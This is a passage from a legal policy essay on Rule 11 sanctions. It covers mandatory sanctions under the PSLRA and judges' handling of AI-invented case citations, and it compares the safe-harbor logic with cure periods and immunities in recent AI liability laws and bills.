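Congress did make sanctions mandatory for one kind of case, the private securities suit. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, the judge must decide at the end of each suit whether every party and lawyer complied with Rule 11, and must sanction any who did not. For a seriously deficient complaint, the law presumes that the right penalty is everything the opponent spent on the case. A violator can overcome this presumption by showing that the violation was trivial or that the payment would be an unreasonable burden.

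This is close to an experiment in sanctions without the 1993 changes. There is no chance to withdraw, the money goes to the opponent, and the judge decides with full hindsight. Judges don't seem to have welcomed it. In *Gurary v. Winehouse*, a New York case, an appeals court sent the case back because the trial judge had made no findings about Rule 11. In 2002 it corrected the judge again, for refusing to treat a partly groundless complaint as a serious violation.

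Sanctions under the act appear to have been rare, which could mean that it deterred bad suits or that judges avoided applying it. Filing figures don't show which. New securities class actions fell in 1996 but had passed their earlier level by 1998, and the same act also required more detailed complaints and delayed access to the defendant's documents, so neither change can be attributed to the sanctions. Still, if mandatory sanctions had worked very well where Congress kept them, supporters of the later bills could have cited them as a strong example.

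### Citations invented by AI

Judges now have discretion over whether to sanction lawyers for citing cases invented by AI, a problem few people could have foreseen in 1993. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers said they couldn't find the decisions. Instead of withdrawing the brief, the passenger's lawyers later submitted what they said were the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000, payable to the court. He wrote that the matter would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem when the airline first objected.

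Judges often raise invented citations themselves, and the 21-day safe harbor doesn't apply when they do. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held in *In re Pennie & Edmonds* (2003) that a judge who sanctions a lawyer without first giving them a chance to withdraw the filing must find bad faith. To sanction the lawyers, Judge Castel therefore had to find that they had been dishonest as well as careless. The federal appeals court in Boston rejected this requirement in 2005, so an honest lawyer who trusted a chatbot may escape a Rule 11 penalty in New York but not in Massachusetts.

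The number of cases involving content invented by AI has risen quickly. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions about such content. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to the legal software company Vaquill AI (2026). In Britain, Lee counted 76 confirmed or suspected cases by September 3 in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), and the total reached 100 eight weeks later in Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

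These counts cover only what courts noticed and wrote about. Charlotin leaves out fake citations that nobody linked to AI, and includes a few cases in which someone alleged the use of AI without proving it. Some of the growth must come from wider use of AI, and some from judges and opponents who have learned to check. Growth may have stopped accelerating. American Legal Blogger (2026) gives a worldwide total of 1,598 for June 9. If that figure comes from the same database, the list grew by about 5.5 cases a day in the first part of the year and 4.8 a day from June to October. Nobody seems to have counted how often sanctioned lawyers file fake citations again.

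Penalties vary widely. Charlotin lists no sanction for a self-represented Florida plaintiff who cited an invented case in a complaint. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them, $3,000 each. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. A judge bound by a mandatory rule would have had to punish that lawyer too, or pretend that there had been no violation. At the other extreme, UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an Alabama case in which the court ordered a lawyer to pay the opponent more than $55,000 and recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practice.

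Most cases cost the offender little. American courts imposed over $145,000 in penalties in the first quarter of 2026, by American Legal Blogger's count, and UIC Law Library counts more than 220 federal cases that quarter. Even if all the money came from those cases, the average would be only about $660 per case. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), another Alabama case, a federal judge decided that fines evidently weren't working, so she publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and reported them to the state bar.

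Larger fines may not solve the problem. Suppose checking a brief's citations takes half an hour and costs $150. If a lawyer thinks there is a 20% chance that one is fake, a 50% chance of getting caught and a $3,000 fine, skipping the check has an expected cost of 0.2 × 0.5 × $3,000 = $300, so the lawyer will check. A lawyer who thinks the chance of a fake is 1% expects to lose only $15, and the fine would have to reach $30,000 before checking seemed worthwhile. The real chance can be high even with specialized products. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which leading AI legal research tools gave false or misleading answers 17% to 33% of the time. Warning lawyers about this may do more than punishing them. UNC Law Library also mentions a new state court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

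Who the offenders are also limits what sanctions can achieve. Only 496 of the 1,598 cases involved licensed lawyers. Most of the others presumably involved people representing themselves, who have no license to lose and may never file another lawsuit. Stanford CIS, a research center at Stanford Law School, studied 114 cases involving lawyers and found that the lawyers overwhelmingly worked alone or in small firms. They represented plaintiffs in 64 of these cases and defendants in 35.

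The courts' experience with AI-invented citations is the best evidence since 1993 for Justice Scalia's view that sanctions should have stayed mandatory. An invented citation is easy to prove and easy to prevent, so the usual reasons for leniency are weak. But a mandatory rule might not deter lawyers any better, since they would have the same mistaken beliefs about AI, and there is no group of courts with mandatory sanctions for comparison. Still, the experience shows that discretionary sanctions can leave a new hazard underpunished for several years.

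No court appears to have held an AI developer liable for citations that its system invented. In March 2026, the American insurance business of Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped a former claimant file baseless papers. In the closest decided case, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users about such errors and the journalist hadn't believed the claim.

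### When a second chance comes too late

The safe harbor works because most of the damage from a groundless filing lies in the future. A lawsuit costs the defendant a little more every week, so withdrawing it early saves most of the expense. If a violation does harm at a rate of h dollars a day, notice comes on day n and the violation would otherwise have lasted until day m, stopping it prevents

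h(m − n)

but does nothing about the hn that people have already lost. A lawsuit withdrawn after 30 days that would have lasted two years leaves about 4% of the harm done. An explosion does all of its harm at once, and is often the first notice that anyone receives.

The people who write American court rules have already recognized this limit. They extended the 1993 changes to bankruptcy courts in 1997, according to the committee notes reprinted in *2012 US Code* (2012), but excluded the petition that starts a bankruptcy from the safe harbor. A petition immediately stops creditors from collecting their debts, and withdrawing it later doesn't undo the consequences.

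Several AI laws and bills offer companies protection of a similar kind:

| Provision | What earns protection | Protection against | Can the harm still be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 rule | Withdrawing the paper within 21 days | Sanctions sought by an opponent | Mostly |
| Texas AI law, in force since January 2026 | Fixing the violation within 60 days of notice | State penalties | Sometimes |
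| Federal RISE Act, introduced in 2025 | Publishing and updating technical documentation | Damages when a professional uses the product | If the professional catches the error |
| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Certification by an approved private body | Claims for injury and property damage | Rarely |
| Illinois SB 3444, introduced in 2026 | Publishing safety reports, and no intent or recklessness | Claims over mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | No |

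The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act is the most similar to Rule 11. It bans a short list of intentional misuses, such as building an AI system to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, and only after giving the company 60 days to *cure* the violation, which means fixing it, documenting the repair and changing its internal policies. If the company does so, the state can't sue.

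Suppose a lender's AI system is designed to reject applicants of one ethnic group. Curing the violation would help later applicants, but not people who had already lost a house because they were rejected. Those people can't sue under the Texas act, though they may have a claim under civil rights law. The legislature recognized that some violations can't be cured, and set penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one. But the act doesn't specify which violations are curable, or whether repairing the system cures an injury that has already happened. A company facing a large penalty will argue that repairing the system is enough.

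A cure period makes more sense for duties that come before any injury. If a developer has left something out of a published safety plan, allowing 60 days to correct it does the public little harm, as long as the system isn't dangerous in the meantime. It also gives the company a reason to cooperate instead of defending the omission, and the 1993 committee wanted lawyers to respond the same way.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect AI developers from liability when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use their products for clients. A developer would have to publish a description of the model and its intended behavior, tell professionals about its limits, and update this documentation within 30 days of discovering a serious new kind of failure. The immunity would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. Under the bill, a client harmed by invented citations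 would normally have to recover from the lawyer.

The idea is that a trained person can catch the error before it injures anyone. A lawyer can check a citation in minutes, but a radiologist can't easily check an AI system's report of a tumor too faint for human eyes. The 30 days also allow more harm than Rule 11's 21 days, because a suspect complaint mostly sits in a file while the lawyer thinks about it, whereas a medical product stays in use. If doctors consult it 1,000 times a day and the newly discovered fault produces a dangerous answer once in 10,000 uses, about three patients will receive one before the deadline. The developer could warn doctors sooner, but the bill gives it little financial reason to.

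California's SB 813, as introduced, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models. A developer sued over an injury could have defended itself by showing that the model was certified at the time. As in Dean Ball's proposal, experts would have set the standard before any accident, which would have protected careful developers from hindsight bias.

But certification doesn't give anyone a second chance to prevent the injury. A developer that discovered a flaw in a certified model might say nothing until the certificate came up for renewal, since it could lose the defense by reporting the flaw. The 1993 rule deals with this problem through the continuing duty, under which a lawyer can't rely on having been careful when signing. A certificate would need a similar condition, protecting a developer only while it reports and repairs the faults it finds. Much would also depend on the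 certifiers, because a lenient one will attract more customers if developers choose and pay them.

SB 3444 in Illinois, which OpenAI supported, is the furthest from the logic of Rule 11. It would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for *critical harms*, including the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. To qualify, a developer would have to publish its safety plans and reports, and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was merely careless would therefore owe nothing for a critical harm, but could still have to pay in full if its model injured one person.

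The best argument for such a bill is that published plans and public oversight do more to prevent disasters than the threat of damages that no developer could pay. But a developer that can't pay all the damages can still lose the assets it has. In Ramakrishnan's example, that risk was enough to make a basic safety program worth its cost under strict liability. With immunity, the expected payment would be zero with or without the program. Unless a court would consider it reckless to skip the program, the developer would save money by publishing its reports and spending nothing more on safety.
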